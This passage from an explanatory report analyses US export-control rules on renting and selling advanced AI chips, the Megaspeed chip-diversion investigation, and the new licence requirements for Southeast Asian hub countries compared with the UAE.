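BIS also expects data centres to find out whether people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers, although the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered. The National Law Review reports that this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight think BIS may be widening the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant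 Computing Power* (2026) goes further and includes companies owned or controlled by people in restricted countries among the covered customers.

These readings give different results for a company headquartered in Singapore whose Chinese founder holds 40% of the shares but most of the votes. The company has no Chinese parent, so a narrow reading of the headquarters test would exclude it. But a data centre operator that stopped checking there would miss information that BIS expects it to have.

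### Changes of use after the sale

A data centre can come under section 744.24 without buying anything new. If an operator starts using its chips for a purpose that needs a licence, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move.

For example, a Norwegian operator could buy 2,000 B200s for European customers without a licence. A year later, it could rent 300 of them, or 10.8 million TPP, to a Chinese company, still without a licence. Renting that company another 50 would bring the total to 12.6 million TPP, so the operator would have to obtain a licence first.

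A customer's status can also change without any action by the operator. If a Chinese group buys a German company that already rents 400 B200s, the data centre will be providing 14.4 million TPP to a restricted-country company. Operators therefore have a reason to reserve the right to suspend service and to require customers to report changes in ownership.

Sellers that ship hardware without a licence must notify their customers that using it above the threshold will require a licence, and that whoever puts it to that use must obtain one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) locates this duty in section 744.24(e). A customer that has received the notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

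### When the data centre will not answer

If a data centre won't or can't give a supplier enough information about how it checks its customers, that is a red flag. According to the wording quoted in the National Law Review, the red flag "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before proceeding. This wording reconciles lawyers' two descriptions of the rule. The supplier may still look for the answer elsewhere, but if it ships without one, BIS will presume that it knew of the prohibited use.

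The Norwegian data centre might refuse to identify its customers because its contracts promise them confidentiality. That reason may be honest, but it leaves the red flag unresolved. The seller could ask for an independent auditor to examine the customer list and report only how much computing power companies from restricted countries use. This might give the seller the information it needs without revealing names, although BIS has not promised to accept such a report.

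### The exception for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which video, product or advertisement to show a user. Section 744.24 requires no licence if the data centre provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI. The exception could be valuable to Chinese shopping and social-media companies, which can need thousands of chips to rank products and posts for customers abroad.

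The exception covers only tools designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting. A company that uses 2,000 H100s to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night does not qualify. An outsider would have trouble detecting this, because both jobs use the same chips and knowing that a GPU is busy isn't enough to tell what it is calculating. BIS would have to rely on the exporter's report, the operator's records or an informant.

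Lawyers also describe the limit on generative AI differently. Legal 500 says the exception excludes systems that incorporate generative models, while WilmerHale says it excludes systems designed or used to generate new content. A shopping site might use a language model to read and rank product descriptions without showing customers any text the model writes. Legal 500's wording would exclude this system from the exception, but WilmerHale's might not.

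### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

The 2023 headquarters control, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, covers hardware "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that these words have always included hardware that such a company buys, even indirectly, and data centres where it remotely uses more than half of the total computing power.

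This test has no minimum size, so it can cover arrangements far below the threshold in section 744.24. The table assumes one Chinese company uses all the chips in the second column.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company uses | TPP it uses | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.9 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | No | No |
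| 5,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | Yes |

A company that built a small data centre for a single Chinese customer may therefore be subject to the older control even if section 744.24 does not apply. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) questions whether companies can still rent bare-metal servers to Chinese users. A bare-metal server gives one customer the whole physical machine, which makes it easier to argue that the server is "for" that customer.

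Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past data-centre deals significant but contestable, and there are several reasons to doubt them. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS had published advice that such services were outside the EAR. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The June 2026 guidance then stated that it did not require bona fide operators to stop using their hardware. A company that read these documents could reasonably have concluded that renting to Chinese customers was lawful.

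BIS has a stronger argument if a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them through a Malaysian company and used all of them, because it is then natural to say that the Malaysian company bought them for the Chinese company. BIS's older advice doesn't settle that case, because it concerned the computing service rather than the earlier sale of the hardware. The argument is much weaker if a cloud provider bought servers for the general market and one Chinese customer later used 51% of them.

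BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". This is consistent with the older control already reaching remote access if that control covered only a data centre's main user and the new section covers large users with a smaller share. Critics could instead take the description as an admission that the older control didn't reach remote access.

Voluntary disclosure, which BIS advises, may reduce a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence about conduct that a court might find lawful. A company that waits still risks a penalty, because the deadline for export cases is five years, so a sale from December 2023 could lead to a penalty as late as December 2028.

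### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale questions whether this power extends to a foreign company that provides a computing service from a foreign country. The firm notes that when BIS earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, BIS seemed to assume that it needed new legislation.

The rule probably has a fairly strong legal basis for sellers and a weaker one for operators who change customers. When a distributor ships a server to Norway, an item is moving, and BIS has long required licences that depend on how the buyer will use an item. The requirement for operators depends on treating a new use as an in-country transfer. An operator could reply that it always used the chips to rent out computing power, so their use did not change when a Chinese customer arrived.

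Courts may not resolve this soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from much of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules. A company might have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest it. Most large data-centre operators depend on future deliveries of American chips, so they have a strong reason to comply even if they doubt the rule.

Government agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split. The House's vote in January showed broad support for restricting remote access, but members who supported the bill might still object to BIS acting without legislation.

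Law firms that advise the industry have focused on the compliance burden and the legal risk of older deals. Holland & Knight expects significant new work for companies throughout the supply chain, and the National Law Review predicts that BIS's claim about the 2023 control will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. The summaries that Holland & Knight and Jones Day published on 1 December 2026 give the same threshold as the original rule.

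### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted-country companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they must "obtain" a licence by then, so applying may not be enough.

WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Suppose a Norwegian data centre imported 1,000 H100s lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese companies ever since. It is not exporting anything in February 2027, and its use of the chips has not changed. Under the rule, operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS could use that threat to stop new deliveries even if it struggled to prove that the existing service was illegal.

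The rule also does not specifically define "significant" for existing services, although WilmerHale thinks BIS means the same 12 million TPP. Steptoe and Jones Day both apply that threshold without qualification. The recommender exception also seems to cover existing services, since BIS mentions it immediately after the 90-day requirement.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it can approve rentals it considers harmless or easy to supervise. An operator abroad can cut off a customer who breaks the licence conditions, which a seller cannot do once its chips are in China. But the outcome of a review is hard to predict, and a data centre operator may have to tell its Chinese customers whether they can stay before BIS decides.

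The policy also treats some rented chips much like exported ones by letting BIS decide which customers may have them. The United States has approved case-by-case sales of H200s to China, and a Norwegian data centre needs a licence to rent 758 of the same chips to Chinese companies. Before November 2026, BIS usually had no chance to decide on rentals.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. The comment period ends 29 days before the deadline for existing services, which gives BIS little time to study the comments and change the requirement. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could follow the earlier rules if they arrived by 19 December 2026.

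### Use below the threshold

A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s in a foreign data centre without triggering section 744.24, if the centre has no other restricted-country customers. That can be enough to train a fairly capable model. China's DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. The same work would take about five months on 757 H100s. Newer leading models usually require far more computing power, so the threshold restricts them more effectively.

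A company could also rent from several unconnected operators, for example 700 H100s from each of five. It would then have 3,500 chips and more than 55 million TPP, but no single data centre would exceed the threshold. Training one large model this way would be hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to split between sites, since each can serve different users. The threshold therefore probably limits training more than everyday use.

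However, splitting would not preserve all existing rentals. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1,026,000 H100s abroad. They would need more than 1,350 unlinked data centres to rent that much at 757 H100s per centre. If they also had to stay below half of each centre's capacity, the centres would need as many chips again for other customers.

The older controls still apply below 12 million TPP. For example, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will support prohibited military-intelligence uses, even if the customer rents only a few. Countries with their own licence requirement, such as Malaysia, are also subject to it whatever the size of the rental.

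### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent chips in Texas.

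CBS News has reported purchases by Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. Such a purchase can be lawful even though the headquarters control would apply to the same sale abroad. A Chinese-owned company in California could buy 10,000 B200s, which have 30 times the TPP threshold, and install them there. Engineers at its parent company in Beijing could then use them remotely. Neither the headquarters control nor section 744.24 would require a licence for this, though other restrictions could apply, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence. The company would need a licence to ship the chips to Beijing.

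US authorities have more power over hardware in California than in Malaysia. They can subpoena the owner's records and seek a search warrant without another government's permission. But they would not learn of the purchase from a licence application, so they would first have to find out who was using the chips. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have provided some of this information for rented computing power, but not for chips a company bought for its own use. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS require a licence for remote access from China, even if the chips never left the United States.

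## What has the investigation of the data-centre company Megaspeed found?

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials suspect that it sent some of its chips to China, and it reportedly rented many others to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, and BIS has put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but no US authority has publicly found that it broke export law. Megaspeed denies illegally transferring chips to China.

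### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. In March 2023 it took its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who became managing director that month. In November 2023 a new holding company, Swiftdata, took over all of Megaspeed's shares. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) identifies Swiftdata's sole shareholder as Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

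US investigators have been examining this ownership because of the headquarters control. If a Chinese company were Megaspeed's ultimate parent, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. Company records show that Megaspeed left 7Road's ownership in March, before the control existed, although Swiftdata's takeover a month after BIS announced the control may look suspicious.

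By the Computex trade fair in 2024, Alice Huang had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed had imported through affiliates by November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia's Jensen Huang* cites a later New York Times figure of more than $4.8 billion over two years. All these figures are for Megaspeed's purchases, although some headlines present the $2 billion as the value of chips smuggled to China.

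Servers in the other cases cost roughly $281,000 to $540,000 each. At those prices, $4.6 billion would buy about 68,000 to 131,000 GPUs if each server held eight. According to the reporting that Epoch AI used, 50,000 GPUs seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres, which would be 38% to 73% of the total.

Megaspeed operates largely in space rented from other companies. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in local data centres. Its Indonesian subsidiary, set up in May 2024, rents space in an industrial estate about 45 km east of Jakarta. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show the Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

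### The investigations in order

The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed their investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The table combines dates from that statement (as Mint reports them), Singapore's home affairs ministry and later reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed |
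| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS checks Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement; the police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed |
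| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes its investigation; Nvidia defends Megaspeed |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police search premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary |
| 26 February 2026 | Singapore returns Alice Huang's passport and she leaves |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

For some months the US and Singaporean investigations ran separately. Singapore says it began its own investigation without a request from any country and learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June check. It describes that check as voluntary, meaning Megaspeed agreed to it.

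### What each check could establish

Investigators could use Nvidia's sales records to see how many chips to look for, but the records may not include every chip, because some of the hardware came through server makers. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, for example, received shipments from Giga Computing, part of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

Nvidia's "no sell" list names companies it has decided not to supply. Nvidia added Megaspeed as a precaution, which does not establish that Megaspeed had broken the law. The listing may not have stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes a New York Times report that Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either directly from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to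 supply Megaspeed. If that is right, the department let the shipments continue while the government was investigating the buyer.

BIS's June check apparently took place at Megaspeed's offices in Singapore, while the servers were supposed to be in other countries. The agents could question Alice Huang and compare the company's paperwork with Nvidia's, but they would also have had to visit the data centres to count the servers. The two departments have not announced what the check found.

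Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centres and said in October 2025 that it had found a small commercial cloud. It also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Such visits have the same limits as BIS's end-use checks. To show that no chips were missing, Nvidia would have had to compare the serial numbers of the chips at every site with those of all the chips Megaspeed had bought, including from resellers.

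"Small" is also an odd description of the region's largest buyer. Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to company records in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Nvidia may have meant small compared with Amazon or Microsoft, whose revenues were far larger than Megaspeed's $294 million in 2024. But if Nvidia's staff saw only a few servers, they should have asked where the rest were.

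Megaspeed's revenue suggests that it had substantial business but doesn't show what kind. If it rented out GPUs for $2 an hour each, a plausible price at the time, $294 million would be the income from about 17,000 GPUs rented all year. It could also have earned some of the money by reselling hardware. Its liabilities of nearly $3 billion show that creditors or customers financed almost all of its assets. Knowing who they were would help investigators decide whether Megaspeed bought the chips for itself or for someone else.

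Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list four months before its October statement, but the listing became public only in November 2026. The listing does not contradict the statement, since a supplier can stop sales while it looks into a customer that turns out to be honest. But readers of the statement did not know that Nvidia had doubted Megaspeed enough to stop selling to it.

In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to make a complete inventory of its GPUs. This could be more informative than any of the visits if the firm checks the serial numbers against suppliers' records and publishes the result. However, Megaspeed is paying for the work, and an inventory made now cannot show where a chip was in 2025. The building owners' electricity records could help with that, because they would show roughly how many servers were running each month.

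### Singapore's findings on Alice Huang

Singapore police are investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. The companies sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared.

In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over those declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. The ministry announced this on 12 November 2026, nearly nine months after she left the country.

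Her formal position may have made it easier to play down her role. The Straits Times reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, but the ministry says that when police investigated her, she was chief executive, chairperson and one of the people who controlled the company.

The finding of insufficient evidence does not clear Megaspeed. The Singaporean authorities attributed it to the limited information they had received from the United States and other countries. They had asked for records from Supermicro, whose servers were relevant to the investigation, and say the company provided only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025 Singaporean officials asked the US authorities to help get the company to cooperate, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). CNA reports that they had received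 little information or assistance as of November 2026.

Singapore has charged four people and four companies with fraud over server purchases, but not Megaspeed. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) names the charged companies as three in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life.

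### The empty racks in Indonesia

Indonesian police searched premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found no GPUs, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, according to a senior official quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Neither the police nor the FBI has published the result.

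If the account is accurate, it suggests that nobody installed GPUs in those racks, but the subsidiary's chips could have been at a different site, since it uses another company's office in Jakarta and rents data-centre space elsewhere. The search would be much stronger evidence if the police had shipping papers for particular GPUs that were supposed to be at the searched premises.

The same official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware went to Indonesia, and said investigators believed that much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kg, so flying 50,000 chips in whole servers would mean moving about 800 tonnes over hundreds of flights. Smugglers could carry far more chips per flight by removing them from the servers. The Indonesian route differs from the Malaysian one that Singapore is investigating, although Megaspeed could have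 used both.

### Were chips moved to China, or rented to Chinese companies?

Nobody has published direct evidence that Megaspeed's chips are in China. The public case that they are there rests on apparently missing chips, empty racks and statements by unnamed officials. Journalists matched the serial numbers of Dell servers in Shanghai to a sale in Singapore, but no comparable match exists for Megaspeed. On 1 December 2026, Reuters described further documents about Megaspeed's purchases and customers. According to HeadTopics' *China-Schmuggel-Firma hat von Nvidia Chips gekriegt*, Reuters stressed that the documents do not show hardware going to China.

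There is more evidence that Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a report that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba. The Reuters documents show that some of Megaspeed's largest deals involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, which also had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. But the documents don't prove the rental, because they don't identify who used the computing power or whether anyone in China had remote access. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, but that denial doesn't address renting.

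Whether any of this was unlawful depends on what happened and when.

| Conduct | Public evidence | US law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Moving controlled chips to China | Circumstantial | Required a licence throughout |
| Renting chips to Alibaba | Press reports and records of large deals with Apex | Generally seemed lawful, but BIS now disputes this for some data centres |
| Selling chips to Megaspeed | Well documented | Generally needed no licence before November 2026, unless Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in a restricted country |

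Sending H100s to China without a licence has been illegal for as long as Megaspeed has had its present name. But Shilov says Megaspeed also bought H800s, which Nvidia designed for China and could sell there until October 2023. A transfer of those chips before then might have been lawful.

The legality of renting is harder to judge because it depends on BIS's disputed reading of the headquarters control. BIS could defend that reading most easily if the deals with Apex showed that Alibaba had financed the servers and used most of them.

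Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so proof that chips reached China would not be enough to establish an offence in Singapore. Prosecutors would have to show fraud or a false declaration. Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips since July 2025. Its trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit and is working with customs to find out whether the company's chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Without a permit, any such export since July 2025 would be illegal under Malaysian law, but the lack of a permit isn't evidence that the chips were exported.

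### The Entity List

BIS filed its rule on 23 November 2026. The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex. It applies to every item subject to the EAR, and licence applications face a presumption of denial. Shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the earlier terms, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

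BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. With this wording, BIS does not assert that diversion happened. The Entity List requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company acts, or may act, against US security interests, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction. The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed as of 25 November. Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business", and Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous".

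Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS had left out Footnote 4, which applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule to a listed company. McGuire argued that without it, the listing might not cover chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its worldwide rule for advanced computing items already covers them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees with BIS about the most powerful chips, but concludes that the omission may leave a gap for less powerful chips made abroad.

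The listing leaves Megaspeed with the chips it already has, and its existing servers can keep running, though spare parts may become difficult to get. Malaysia's response could have a faster effect, because the government plans to tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Speedmatrix rents its space, so it would have nowhere to run its servers if the data centres complied.

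### The dispute over the Commerce Department's handling

BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China.

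Both explanations imply that the government could have acted earlier. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defence, Energy and Treasury Departments decides on listings and can add a company by majority vote. Other departments therefore had some power to push for a listing, although the Commerce Department chairs the committee and publishes its decisions. The government can have good reasons to wait, since a listing may warn suspects that they are under investigation, but the New York Times had made the case public by October 2025.

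The reason the case moved to the Justice Department is also in dispute. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department stopped investigating Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Next Web said in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* that it had not verified the report. The joint US statement describes the Justice Department taking the lead as the next step after the June 2025 check. Both accounts could be true, because a criminal case would normally go to prosecutors whatever Nvidia did.

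Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia* includes further details that a Commerce Department official gave Reuters. In August 2025 Nvidia asked to meet one of the investigators, and its representatives said Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had allowed them to contact the staff on the case directly. Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because it had sold to Megaspeed and defended it in public, though a supplier may also have good reason to talk to investigators, since it has records they need. Nvidia says it contacts the department to provide information, answer questions and seek guidance, and BIS again says it follows the rules.

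Pressure on the department grew after reports in autumn 2026 of a relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, and of US suspicions that she was working for Chinese intelligence. Sharma's *Suspected Chinese spy banned from Singapore following investigation* reports that China denies the spying claim and that US Attorney General Todd Blanche says the Justice Department has reached no definitive conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened, and the Commerce Department posted the listing hours later. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. The reported relationship is still a reason for outsiders to want independent confirmation of what Nvidia said about Megaspeed.

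Congress had begun to act before the listing. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required the Commerce Department to decide within 30 days whether to list Megaspeed, with interim restrictions, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On 19 November, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick whether the department had let Nvidia interfere in the investigation, and requested documents by 1 December. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate.

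## Why does the United States now license chips to Singapore, Malaysia and other hub countries?

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says it added the requirement because these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sales there generally needed no licence before then, so BIS had no applications to examine.

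### What the five-country rule requires

The requirement covers advanced chips, the servers containing them, and related software and technology. It applies to shipments "to or within" the five countries, so a Malaysian company that resells a server to another Malaysian company also needs a licence. It applies regardless of how the buyer intends to use the goods. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, but National Law Review notes that one for manufacturing remains available in some circumstances. This matters to Malaysia and Thailand, which have large electronics industries.

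BIS reviews applications case by case and considers three factors: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the host country's own export controls work, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two depend on the host government, so an honest Malaysian data-centre operator could have trouble getting chips because of weaknesses in Malaysian customs that it can't fix. That risk also gives the Malaysian government a reason to fix them.

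The table combines A&O Shearman's summary of the review policies with the exemptions.

| Destination and recipient | Licence needed because of the destination? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No | None |
| The five countries, US-headquartered recipient | No, but the seller must report monthly | None |
| The five countries, anyone else | Yes | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE), approved recipient | No | None |
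| UAE, anyone else | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries licensed since 2023 and not under an arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| China, certain chips such as the H200 | Yes | Case by case |
| China, more powerful chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |

On paper, it is now harder for a bank in Singapore to get chips than for a bank in Kazakhstan. BIS reviews H200 applications for both Singapore and China "case by case", though that doesn't mean it will approve the same share for each. Unlike a seller to Kazakhstan, a seller to Singapore cannot plan on approval.

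The Secretary of Commerce may add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### One shipment, two buyers

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan plans to ship 90 servers with eight B200 chips each to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, in January 2027. The order contains 720 chips totalling 25.9 million TPP and would cost about $29 million at the earlier estimate of $326,000 per server.

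If the buyer is a US cloud company or its Malaysian subsidiary, the seller doesn't need a licence under the five-country rule. The seller confirms where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, ships the servers and sends BIS a report by the first business day of the following month, in this case 1 February. The report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It also gives the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date.

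If the buyer is a Malaysian operator, the seller has to apply for a licence and wait. BIS may refuse it or attach conditions, even if the servers are going into the same building as a US company's.

The worldwide data-centre test applies to both buyers. The seller must ask each about its customers, and would need a licence under that test if it knew that either buyer would rent more than 333 of the B200s to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit is looser for an order of this size. The company requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A partner that applied that cap to these 720 chips could rent 352 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than BIS's threshold.

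Both buyers also need a licence to resell the servers. For example, the US company will need one if it sells ten of them to a Malaysian bank in 2028.

The exclusion for US companies depends heavily on where a company is headquartered. Several defendants in the Texas, Florida and California cases ran small American companies, and a smuggler could set one up and open a Malaysian branch. BIS would learn the recipient's name from the monthly report, but possibly not until the servers had left for China. Law firms describe the exclusion as applying if the ultimate consignee "or" end user is American. If either is enough, a US company might also be able to receive servers for a Malaysian user without a licence.

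### Why the UAE gets better terms

BIS relaxed the rules for the UAE four months before it tightened them for Malaysia and Singapore. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, a category mostly for close allies. This alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS added a provision that keeps the requirement unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a list of approved recipients.

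Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives the initial list. It includes UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies. The companies on it are eight US companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, and G42's cloud business, Core42. If G42 and Core42 don't become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list.

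Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. BIS will consider their ability to comply and their record, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process undefined. These companies can also apply for ordinary licences, with a presumption of approval. BIS has promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, another company headquartered in the UAE.

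For smaller American companies, the UAE's terms are stricter than Malaysia's. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, was not on the July list, so a seller would need a licence to supply it in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor. The data-centre test still applies to approved recipients, so G42 can't freely rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The assurances from the UAE

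The July rule builds on an AI agreement that the United States and the UAE made in May 2025. In return for access to chips, the UAE reaffirmed that it would make matching investments in AI data centres in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). The UAE also committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of US technology.

BIS gives several reasons to trust that commitment. It calls the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and has an export control officer there who works with local authorities. It also cites military cooperation, including the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, and Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion.

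Only some of these reasons relate to diversion. An officer in the country can inspect data centres, and a working customs service can stop a shipment to China. Matching investments provide no such checks, although they give the UAE more to lose if the relationship breaks down. BIS describes the UAE as a trade hub with a highly connected logistics network, much like the one that makes Singapore attractive to smugglers. The difference in treatment therefore seems to reflect defence and investment ties as well as the risk of diversion.

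### Comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let 18 allies and partners, including Norway, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, buy chips without a licence. Neither the five countries nor the UAE was among them. BIS would have reviewed licence applications for many other countries with a presumption of approval until each country reached its cap.

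Companies could have avoided individual licences by joining one of two programmes for approved data centres. "Universal" status would have let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world, if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and no more than 7% in any other country. "National" status would have let companies from most other countries build data centres in specified places up to a specified size.

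| Recipient | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company in Norway | No licence | No licence |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | Universal status, with at most 7% of its chips there | No licence or cap, but monthly reports |
| British cloud company in Malaysia | Universal status, with the same limit | Licence, case by case |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | National status, or a licence within the country's cap | Licence, case by case |
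| Indian company in India | National status, or a licence within the country's cap | No licence |

The table leaves out the older rule's exception for small orders, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The 90 servers in the Johor example total just under that limit, so the Malaysian operator could have received them without a licence. Under the November rule, it needs a licence for even one server.

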